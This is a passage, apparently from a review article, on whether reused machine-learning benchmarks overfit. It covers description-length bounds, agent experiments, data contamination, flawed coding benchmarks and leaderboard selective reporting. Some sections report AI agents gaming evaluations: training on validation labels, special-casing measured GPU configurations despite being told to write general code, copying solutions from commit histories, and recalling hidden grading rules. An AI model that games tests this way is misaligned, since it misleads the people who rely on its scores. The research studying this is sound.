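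Kaggle provides a weaker test. Its leaderboards gave entrants a score for every submission, not only for new bests, yet Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting. Overfitting can therefore stay small without a leaderboard rule like the Ladder. But entrants may have chosen to ignore most of their scores, and the submission data don't show which ones they paid attention to.

Language model benchmarks that publish a score for each task could be used to test whether overfitting has stayed small mainly because researchers attend to a single record or because models are similar. In the first case, these benchmarks should show larger adaptivity gaps than equally large and equally reused benchmarks with one score. In the second, the number of published scores should matter little as long as the models keep making the same mistakes. Allouah and Duchi suggest tracing which comparisons guided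 the development of later models, then checking on fresh samples from the same population whether the gains persist.

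## Are successful methods too simple to memorize a test set?

Another possible explanation is that successful methods are too simple to hold much information about a particular test set. A research group may have seen thousands of scores, but it can often describe its winning method in a paragraph that names a type of network, a training procedure and some settings. If someone else can build an equally good model from that paragraph, the method can't depend on the peculiarities of thousands of test images, because the paragraph is too short to record them.

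### Counting descriptions instead of scores

Suppose someone can rebuild a model from a message of $B$ bits. Only $2^B$ such messages exist, so the researcher could have ended up with at most $2^B$ models. If the recipient's way of turning messages into models doesn't depend on the test set, one could list all of these models before drawing the test examples. The bound for models fixed in advance then applies with $k = 2^B$, and the margin of error is

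$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{B\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With a 100-bit message, 10,000 test examples and a 5% risk of failure, the margin is $\sqrt{(69.3 + 3.7)/20{,}000} \approx 0.060$, or 6.0 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the number of scores the researcher saw, so the margin is the same after ten submissions as after a million.

The majority-vote attack shows how many bits overfitting can take. Someone who already has the thousand random lists still needs one bit per list to know which ones to flip. A 1,000-bit message allows a gap of up to 18.7 points, and the attack produces about 10.

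The message only has to describe the training procedure, because the recipient has the same training data and can run the procedure to compute the network's parameters. A large network has millions of parameters, and a message that listed them all would be far too long for the bound to be useful.

However, the recipient must know nothing about the test set. Someone who has studied the leaderboard could rebuild the top model from the message "use the winner", but that message is short only because they already have the information it leaves out.

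### The referee who slept through the benchmark years

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, avoid this problem by imagining an expert referee who fell asleep when the organizers created the test set and has just woken up, like the character in Washington Irving's story. The referee knows everything known about machine learning before that moment but nothing discovered since. A model's description length is the fewest bits that would allow this referee to reproduce its result.

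For an ImageNet model, the message can include "train with momentum 0.9" without explaining it, because momentum was a familiar training technique before 2012. But the message must define batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, because that technique came later and may have become popular partly by raising scores on ImageNet. Arora and Zhang turned its formula into a diagram with 12 nodes and 12 connections, which takes about 100 bits to describe.

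They counted the bits in a description of ResNet-152, a deep network from 2015. For the English parts, they allowed either one bit per character or ten bits per word. The ten-bit figure assumes a vocabulary of 875 words, as in the simplified English of aircraft maintenance manuals. They did each count both with and without letting the referee know about AlexNet, whose designers had worked mainly on data from an earlier ImageNet contest. The totals ranged from 426 to 1,032 bits.

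ResNet-152's measured top-5 error was 4.49%. Using a version of the bound that is tighter when errors are rare, Arora and Zhang concluded with 95% confidence that its population error was at most 7.39% by the shortest count and 9.49% by the longest, so its adaptivity gap was at most 2.9 or 5.0 points. These limits are informative even though tens of thousands of papers had used the test set, whereas the ceiling based on the number of scores guarantees nothing after that much reuse.

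The result is still consistent with the gap of a few points that the replication studies could not rule out. It also can't show which of two good models is better. For example, DenseNet-264, another network, had a measured error of 5.29% and upper limits between 8.08% and 10.35%, which overlap with those for ResNet-152.

The bit counts are partly a matter of judgement, since no one tested whether a referee could produce a ResNet from the 426-bit description. Arora and Zhang also chose the referee's vocabulary of mathematical operations and network layers in 2021, when they knew which ones had proved useful, so their counts may be slightly too low.

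### Rebuilding an agent's model from 32 tokens

AI agents make it possible to run the experiment, because a new copy of an agent has no memory of what an earlier copy saw. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used agents based on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus, which wrote and ran their own training programs. A validation set took the place of the reused benchmark, and the researchers kept a further set of examples hidden from every agent to check for overfitting. The experiment worked as follows:

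1. An explorer agent repeatedly changes a training program, trains a model and receives its validation score, for up to several hundred rounds.
2. Whenever the explorer sets a new record, a second agent reads its logs and condenses the method into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software cuts off anything longer.
3. A fresh agent, the reproducer, receives only this prompt, the training data and some basic instructions. It has no access to the validation set or the explorer's code, and it may not tune the method further.
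4. The researchers score the reproducer's model on the validation set. They count it as a success unless the explorer's score is more than 5% better in relative terms.

| Task | Examples in the validation set | Records rebuilt from 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Classifying synthetic gene-expression data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Judging the sentiment of sentences (SST-2) | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
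| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Predicting Wikipedia text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |
| Removing noise from CIFAR-100 images | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 photographs | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |

*Results of Bertran and colleagues. In total, 38 of 41 records passed.*

Prompts of 64 tokens had the same success rate on every task. The explorers had not overfitted noticeably in the first place, since their scores on the validation set and the hidden examples stayed close on all eight tasks.

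Some methods could be shortened much further. One explorer developed a language model with about 30 settings that differed from the defaults, and reproducers matched its performance from a prompt of only 16 tokens. With eight tokens, performance fell sharply because the prompt no longer included the batch size and two details of the network's design.

As a check, Bertran and colleagues gave reproducers a blank prompt on six of the tasks. These reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the original prompts contained useful information.

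On some tasks, the 5% criterion is too lenient to show that the prompts captured what the explorers had learned. With a blank prompt, reproducers reached 91.1% on SST-2, while the best model from a related experiment with the same kind of explorer reached about 94.3%. The relative difference is 3.5%, so a blank prompt would probably have passed. The census task has the same problem, with 79.2% against 81.9%. The eight successes on these two tasks are therefore weak evidence. The gene-expression task is much more informative, because reproducers reached only 61.8% with a blank prompt, while the best model in the related experiment reached 74.9%.

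### How much information the scores provided

The theorem guarantees much less than the experiment found. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt can hold more than 500 bits. For a validation set of 5,000 examples, the formula then allows a gap of nearly 20 points.

The formula is this loose because it counts the whole description, including choices that would have been the same whatever the validation set contained. An agent doesn't need a validation score to know that convolutional networks work well on photographs. Only the choices it makes because of the scores can carry information about the validation examples.

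Bertran and colleagues limited that information directly in a second experiment. The explorer could submit up to 50 models and learned only whether each one had beaten the best so far. This resembles Blum and Hardt's Ladder, but reveals no scores and requires no minimum margin. The run ended after the seventh record. Since the first submission always sets a record, the other six can occur in at most $\binom{49}{6}$ arrangements, or about 14 million. The feedback that led to the seventh record therefore contained less than 24 bits of information.

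On all eight tasks, these explorers did as well as or slightly better than those that received full scores. Bertran and colleagues suggest that agents mostly choose between methods that differ enough for a yes or no to be sufficient. This fits the explanation that overfitting stays small because developers react mainly to clear improvements.

The resulting guarantee is strong enough to be useful. On the five classification tasks, the 95% margins of error ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual differences between scores on the validation set and the hidden examples ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points. On CIFAR-10, where the final model scored 94%, the basic formula gives a margin of 4.7 points, and the version adapted to high accuracies reduces this to about 2.5.

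The guarantee in the one-bit experiment covers the explorer's own models, but in the short-prompt experiment it covers only the models that the reproducers built. A close match between the explorer's model and the reproducer's suggests that the explorer's method was simple, but it does not bound the explorer's adaptivity gap.

### Letting agents train on the answers

If short descriptions rule out overfitting, a reproducer should not be able to match an explorer that has overfitted. Bertran and colleagues tested this by giving explorers the validation examples with their labels and telling them their sole objective was to maximize the validation score. On several tasks, they made overfitting easier by shrinking the validation set (from 5,000 images to 200 on CIFAR-10, for example) or adding wrong labels.

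The explorers took advantage of this by training on the validation examples, either alone or mixed with the training data. At 38 of 102 records, the validation score was more than 10% better in relative terms than the score on the hidden examples. In all 38 cases, reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer. They also failed in 6 of the other 64, so the method detected every case of overfitting and wrongly flagged 9% of the rest.

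The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose an explorer scores 88% on the validation set and 79% on hidden examples. A reproducer passes if it scores at least 83.8% on the validation set, which it has never seen, so its model would have to be almost five points more accurate than the explorer's was on hidden examples. A reproducer whose model is only as good as the explorer's will nearly always fail in such cases.

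The stress test also covers only crude overfitting, in which agents train on the answers. Adaptive overfitting through scores alone could involve many small choices that each scored slightly better on the validation set by chance, and a short prompt might preserve some of them. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to model subtler forms of benchmark overuse. Their ordinary runs had too little overfitting to show whether short prompts would remove it.

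### What the agents already knew

Arora and Zhang's referee knows nothing about research from the years when the benchmarks were in use, but Claude Opus learned from text written during those years. CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SST-2 are old public datasets, so the model may have seen some of their test examples (contamination), and it has very probably read about which methods score well on them. A short prompt can therefore refer to a method that thousands of researchers selected using the same test examples.

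Bertran and colleagues recognize that knowledge from pretraining would bypass both of their limits on information. They argue that the agents probably did not rely on memorized validation data, because explorers improved over many rounds instead of starting with their best model, and because reproducers did worse with very short prompts. These observations make it unlikely that the agents knew the best recipe from the start, but they are weaker evidence that the agents had no general preference for methods that had done well on these benchmarks.

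The hidden examples can't detect overfitting inherited from earlier research either. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Bertran and colleagues randomly divided the public evaluation images into a validation half and a hidden half. If years of research had fitted common methods to those images, the scores on both halves would be inflated equally and would still match. The experiment therefore measures only how much one agent overfits during its own search.

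The gene-expression task avoids both problems because the researchers generated its data themselves. Prompts also made the clearest difference on this task. But it provides only four of the 41 records, all from data with a simple artificial structure.

### Longer searches on Kaggle tasks

Other experiments with research agents initially seemed to show much more overfitting. MLE-bench tests agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions and awards medals by comparing their scores with the human entrants' scores. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, ran several agents for 24 hours on 22 of these competitions. An agent called AIDE kept improving its validation scores, but its medal rate on the real test sets levelled off and then fell slightly. Choosing each agent's final model by test score instead of validation score would have raised its medal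 rate by 9 to 13 points.

Toledo and colleagues call this systematic overfitting, but the 9 to 13 points are not an adaptivity gap. Part of the difference is luck from picking the highest test score, as in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment. Medals can also magnify small differences, because a tiny change in score may move an agent across a threshold.

Several of the same researchers later found a different cause for the decline. In the earlier setup, agents split the data themselves and reported their own validation scores. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the decline under these conditions on 30 competitions. The researchers then used one fixed split for all candidates, hid the validation labels from the agents and calculated the scores outside the agents' control.

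With self-reported scores, the average agent ranked above about 57% of human entrants after 24 hours and 56% after 72 hours. With the fixed evaluation, it ranked above 72% after 24 hours and 76% after 72 hours. Choosing the final model using the same examples that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it using untouched examples. If the search had badly overfitted the first set, using untouched examples should have led to clearly better choices.

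Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the earlier decline to noise and errors in the evaluation. A candidate could win because of a lucky split of the data, or because a bug in its scoring code gave it a perfect score. The improved setup changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each problem contributed. It does show that reusing the same validation examples for every candidate need not cause a decline. Reuse may help by making the scores comparable, as Yadav and Bottou argued for MNIST. Choosing the best candidate would still have gained about four percentile points, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting could become a problem as agents receive more computing power.

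Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a benchmark published in September 2026, provides similar evidence from newer models. On its 29 tasks, agents can submit as often as they like for 24 hours, and they see their validation scores but never their hidden-test scores. The average hidden-test results kept improving throughout the 24 hours, although in one published run the hidden-test score fell after the agent found a model with a better validation score.

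Bespoke Labs also condensed the lessons of earlier searches into a one-sentence hint and gave it to agents starting a much shorter run. On 22 tasks, the hint raised Claude Opus 5's average hidden-test result from 0.441 to 0.547, compared with 0.592 after the full search. It raised Muse Spark 1.3's from 0.403 to 0.447, compared with 0.449. The hint provided about 70% of the full search's gain for Claude Opus 5 and nearly all of it for Muse Spark 1.3, which supports the claim that useful discoveries are easy to describe. Unlike the main experiment of Bertran and colleagues, this one measured success on hidden data.

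### Small mistakes along the way

A search can improve overall while accepting some changes that don't help. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted these mistakes in an experiment on classifying types of forest. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier, and results on a fixed set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples determined whether to accept one. Under existing acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement.

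Their own rule, REUSE, reveals to the proposing model only which change it has accepted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible decision histories grows. It accepted no false improvements, and the final classifiers were within 0.04 points of the best alternative. But REUSE can miss small gains. For example, suppose it has accepted five changes by round 100, and a new candidate disagrees with the current classifier on 5% of examples. With 10,000 examples and a 5% risk of error, REUSE can reliably detect only improvements of more than about 2.2 points, by Sun and colleagues' formula.

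Sun and colleagues say that earlier methods, including that of Bertran and colleagues, don't fully account for reuse. This criticism seems too strong for the one-bit experiment, whose bound also counts every possible history of decisions. But the bound limits only the error in each model's score, so it doesn't guarantee that every new record is a real improvement.

### When a few tokens are enough to overfit

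A method's short description limits overfitting only if the benchmark has many examples. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied agents that write fast programs for graphics processors. The agents received speed measurements for a few configurations, such as particular input sizes, and kept each program that beat the previous best. Gallego then tested the final programs on a configuration not used in the search.

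The agents had been told to write programs that worked in general, but 16 of the 53 programs that were at least 5% faster on the measured configurations showed no comparable speedup on the new one. Gallego attributes nine of these failures to special tuning for the measured configurations, three to strategies that suited only the measured data, and two to code that gave wrong results elsewhere. The other two were harmless, because the new configuration left almost no room for a speedup.

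In one case, every measured configuration had a parameter $d$ equal to 2. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast routine for that value, which made the program about eight times faster on the benchmark but 10% slower than the original when $d$ was 3. The condition "if $d$ equals 2" takes only a few tokens, so it would fit in a 32-token prompt. The description-length bound doesn't rule out this kind of overfitting, because if we treat three configurations as test examples, a message of only ten bits already makes the margin of error larger than 100 points.

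Gallego's 30% failure rate reflects both adaptive overfitting and a distribution gap, which arose because the new configurations differed from the measured ones by design.

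## Do language model benchmarks hold up as well?

The studies of image benchmarks and Kaggle competitions could focus on adaptive overfitting because other ways of inflating a score were rare. Nearly everyone who competed on ImageNet trained on the same published images, and Kaggle kept the test labels secret. Language models learn from text from much of the public internet, which can include the benchmarks. Each developer chooses its own training data and rarely publishes it. A language model's score can therefore mislead in at least four ways.

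| Problem | How it raises the score | What happens on fresh questions of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive overfitting | Developers choose between models by their scores on the same questions | The score falls |
| Contamination | Test questions or answers are in the training data | The score falls if the model memorized them |
| Training on the test task | Developers train the model on the type of question tested | The score holds up |
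| Selective reporting | Developers test many versions and publish only the best score | The lucky part of the score disappears, but any real advantage remains |

A new test set measures the combined effect of adaptive overfitting and contamination but can't separate them. On CIFAR-10, contamination from near-duplicate images explained only a small part of the drop in accuracy.

Training on the test task doesn't cause scores to drop on new test questions. A student who works through hundreds of past exam papers does better on next year's exam too. The improvement is real, but it may be weak evidence of the wider abilities the exam is supposed to represent. This hardly mattered for comparisons on ImageNet, because every model had trained on the same task.

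Selective reporting overlaps with adaptive overfitting because the highest of many scores is partly luck. Fregonara and colleagues found this when they tuned models on the test set. But selective reporting also hides the other scores from outsiders. A language model developer can test 30 versions and publish one score, whereas Kaggle records every submission, so Roelofs and colleagues could examine the failures along with the successes.

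### New problems for an old maths test

An early replication for language models used the ImageNet study's method on GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write a new test set of 1,205 problems, GSM1k, without help from any language model.

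The writers saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that took the same number. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. The researchers also removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. This left 1,205 of the initial 2,108 problems.

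The two sets seem to be about equally hard. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems in GSM1k. It fell for Phi and Mistral models of almost every size, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. GSM1k has 1,205 problems, so the margin of error for a model that solves 80% of them is about 2.3 points. Luck can therefore explain the smallest drops but not the largest.

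To test whether leaked problems caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test set. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Memorization probably explains part of the drop, but much of the variation has some other cause.

Even the affected models had learned to solve problems. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. The largest Mistral model was the only one in its family without a drop. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong model can solve new problems of this difficulty whether or not it has seen the old ones than that Mistral took special care with just one model's data.

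These results put an upper limit on how much adaptive overfitting or contamination could have affected the strongest models, because either would have lowered accuracy on new problems. Allouah and Duchi's attacks show that language model benchmarks are vulnerable to adaptive overfitting, but the GSM1k results show no sign that it had affected these models much by 2024.

### Models that recite the test

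By November 2026, there was much more direct evidence of contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which are language models trained to continue text but not yet trained further to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model several solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote out its full text, any answer options and the correct answer, none of which were in the prompt.

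Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often reproduced the test set in order. After answering one question from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, it wrote 15 more, and 14 of them completely matched the next questions in the test set. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it reproduced an official solution and a description with the original misspelling "examble".

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | GSM8K problems leaked | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
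|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

*Results from Benchleaking Is Accelerating.*

Marking the leaked questions wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last. The adjustment also removes credit for questions ERNIE could have answered without the leak, so the new ranking doesn't show that it is the weakest of the four. Its GSM8K score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the problems had not leaked, so its adjusted score could not have been higher than 19.9%. ERNIE was right on about 86% of the problems that had not leaked, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. The same calculation for OpenBookQA gives 97% for questions that had not leaked and 99% for leaked ones.

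If none of the unmatched GSM8K problems had leaked, the leaks would have added only about five points. Some probably did leak, since a model can memorize a problem without reproducing it in this experiment, and a small change in wording prevents a match. The published scores therefore can't show where ERNIE belongs among the four, but a new test set like GSM1k could.

Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, show how much deliberate contamination can inflate scores. They trained a model with only 69 million parameters on the test questions of nine of the ten benchmarks in HELM Lite, a public suite for language models. It outscored every model on the leaderboard, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on all nine, but scored less than 7% on the tenth.

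Contamination can also involve grading rules that test designers never show to the model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an earlier audit of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks on a computer. According to an automatic judge, Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to state hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks while working normally, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task about harmonizing a melody, it included the permitted range of each of the four voices, which only the hidden tests specified. A model might guess some rules from general knowledge, but the large difference between the two models makes guessing less convincing as the whole explanation.

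### Coding benchmarks that OpenAI dropped

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 public software projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and it succeeds if its changes pass tests it can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination and faulty tests as the reasons.

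The official repairs are public, and many developers train models on code from these projects. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the official repair or exact details of the description for some tasks.

The faulty tests made such knowledge more useful. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, such as tests that require a function name the description never mentions. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who had never seen the repairs would be unlikely to pass much more than 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its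 written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description left out, and correctly linked it to a later version of the software.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, but it did not measure how much that exposure raised them. A model that reproduces a fix when prompted has almost certainly seen it, but might have solved the task without having seen it.

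OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder leaks. The leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a pass rate of 80.3% means that models passed some of the broken ones. Some of these had tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair. Models may have passed others by guessing the hidden requirements or by having seen them.

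Models can also find the answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, its leakage checks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

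### Practising the type of question

A benchmark can mislead even if none of its questions leak. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines how developers use knowledge of a benchmark's type of task. Some add question-and-answer data early in training, and others choose the mixture of training data that gives the best benchmark scores. The paper treats these practices as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but shows that they can strongly affect comparisons between models.

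They tested 56 base models on GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. To compare newer and older models fairly, they accounted for the amount of computation used in training, $C$, by fitting the equation

$$A = \alpha\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $r$ is the accuracy of guessing, and $c_e$ is the point at which more computation starts to help. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation.

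The newer models scored about 7 points higher than the older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same extra data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K, and tested the models again. The gap almost disappeared, mainly because the older models improved much more.

They also recreated the lead on purpose by giving copies of older models some of this extra training, then compared the copies with the originals.

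| Comparison | Lead on MMLU | Lead on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same models after equal extra training | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with extra training over the originals | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| The same two groups after equal extra training | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

*Results from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.*

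Another experiment suggests that contamination was not the main cause. On two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, researchers usually score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked the models to choose one, as MMLU does, newer models had a large lead on the same questions. Memorizing the questions should have helped under both methods, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice tests.

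Newer models can still be better than older ones, because the result compares models at equal computation. Developers have used more computation over time, and this still raised accuracy after the extra training. The main analysis covers only base models of up to 70 billion parameters, though the study found similar effects in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. The 19-point lead on GSM8K is a real advantage for someone who wants a model to answer maths problems without further training, but it is misleading as evidence of a more efficient way to build generally capable models.

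Equal preparation also makes different benchmarks agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks before and after training every model on each benchmark's own training examples. Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76, measured by Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. Without ties, two benchmarks order a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of model pairs the same way, so agreement rose from 76% to 88% of pairs. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found a similar increase in agreement between the maths benchmarks GSM8K and MathQA, using a method that needs no training examples.

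The remaining disagreement suggests that the benchmarks also measure different abilities. Giving every model the same preparation changes what the ranking measures, from how well models do as released to how well they could do after further training. Someone who plans to use a model as released may care more about the first ranking.

### Publishing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, has no fixed test questions to memorize. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard turns these votes into ratings using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating competitors from pairwise results. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties.

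*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Developers did not have to publish the ratings of versions they dropped. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

A developer can get a higher rating by testing the same model more than once, because each rating depends on a limited number of votes and varies by chance. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of one Cohere model without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

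LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the two copies overlap. This doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy ratings benefits from the noise.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best rating by about 50 points, although a summary in their paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions. LMArena replied that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the ratings vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

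Much of the disagreement comes from what each side simulated. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes identical submissions, so any gain is luck. Singh and colleagues simulated versions that differ in quality, so part of their gain comes from finding a version that visitors prefer. The ratings of the two identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. The highest of 20 normally distributed ratings is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so with that few votes, luck alone would add about 20 points. A 20-point gain means winning only slightly more votes, but it is larger than the rating gap that contained four models.

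LMArena also said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and allowed any developer to test private versions. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's rating would be labeled "provisional" until it had received 2,000 new votes after release. New votes correct a rating that was high by luck, but the developer still benefits from having had more versions to choose from. LMArena considers that advantage legitimate because it helps developers find their best models. The programmer Simon Willison objected that LMArena's first reply had not addressed the incentive to submit dozens of versions and publish only the highest-rated one.

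Private testing also gives developers more of the visitors' prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The same training did little for the other tasks they tested, which makes this another case of training on the test task. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how much human votes would change.

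### Whether rankings hold up on fresh questions

Rankings on ImageNet barely changed with new images, partly because whatever inflated the old scores affected all the models similarly. This isn't true of language models if their developers train on different amounts of test material. ERNIE reproduced 80% of GSM8K from memory and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less than 1%, so any inflation is unlikely to affect their scores equally. In a similar case, Fregonara and colleagues tuned only one model on the test set, and the rankings changed a lot.

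GSM1k supports this concern for models with similar scores. If one model scores 8% lower on new problems and another scores the same, the first can fall behind even if it clearly led on GSM8K. Larger differences are more reliable, since no model's score in the study dropped drastically on the new problems.

A more recent comparison uses MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Kimi stayed ahead, but two models are weak evidence about rankings, and with 89 tasks its remaining lead of 5.5 points could be chance. The changes may also have made the tasks harder, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop in either model's score.

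Comparisons across benchmarks cover many more systems. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) tried to predict how 44 recent systems would rank on a benchmark. Predictions based on the systems' published scores on other benchmarks put 83% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests that rankings agree because models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once, so a single dimension of general capability accounts for most of the variation in scores.

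This makes it unlikely that rankings mostly reflect tuning to individual benchmarks. But agreement between public benchmarks can't rule out contamination, because training data that include one test set may well include others. ERNIE reproduced large parts of HumanEval, OpenBookQA and GSM8K, and leaks like these would raise a model's scores on several benchmarks at once.

Language models that are far apart in ability therefore probably rank in the same order on fresh questions. For models whose scores differ by a few points, the evidence is much weaker than it was for ImageNet.

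## Do gains on a reused benchmark carry over to different data?

Benchmark scores can be misleading even without adaptive overfitting. A tumour detector may be as accurate on new scans from the same hospitals as it was on the test set, yet fail at a hospital that stains its tissue samples differently. A model can also raise its score by learning to repeat labelling mistakes that the training and test data share. A new test set built the same way would not reveal either problem.

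The claim that scores replicate is easy to confuse with the claim that rankings do. If scores replicate, a model with 90% accuracy on the benchmark gets about 90% on other data. If rankings replicate, the better of two models on the benchmark is also better on other data. Rankings can hold while scores fall, as they did on ImageNetV2, but its images came from the same website and covered the same classes as the original ImageNet images.

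### A straight line between old and new accuracy

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern under larger changes in the data. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to recent neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on data like its training data and on data that differed from it. They then plotted the probits of the two accuracies against each other.

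| Original data | New data | Models | $R^2$ of a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another replication | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same ten classes, with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
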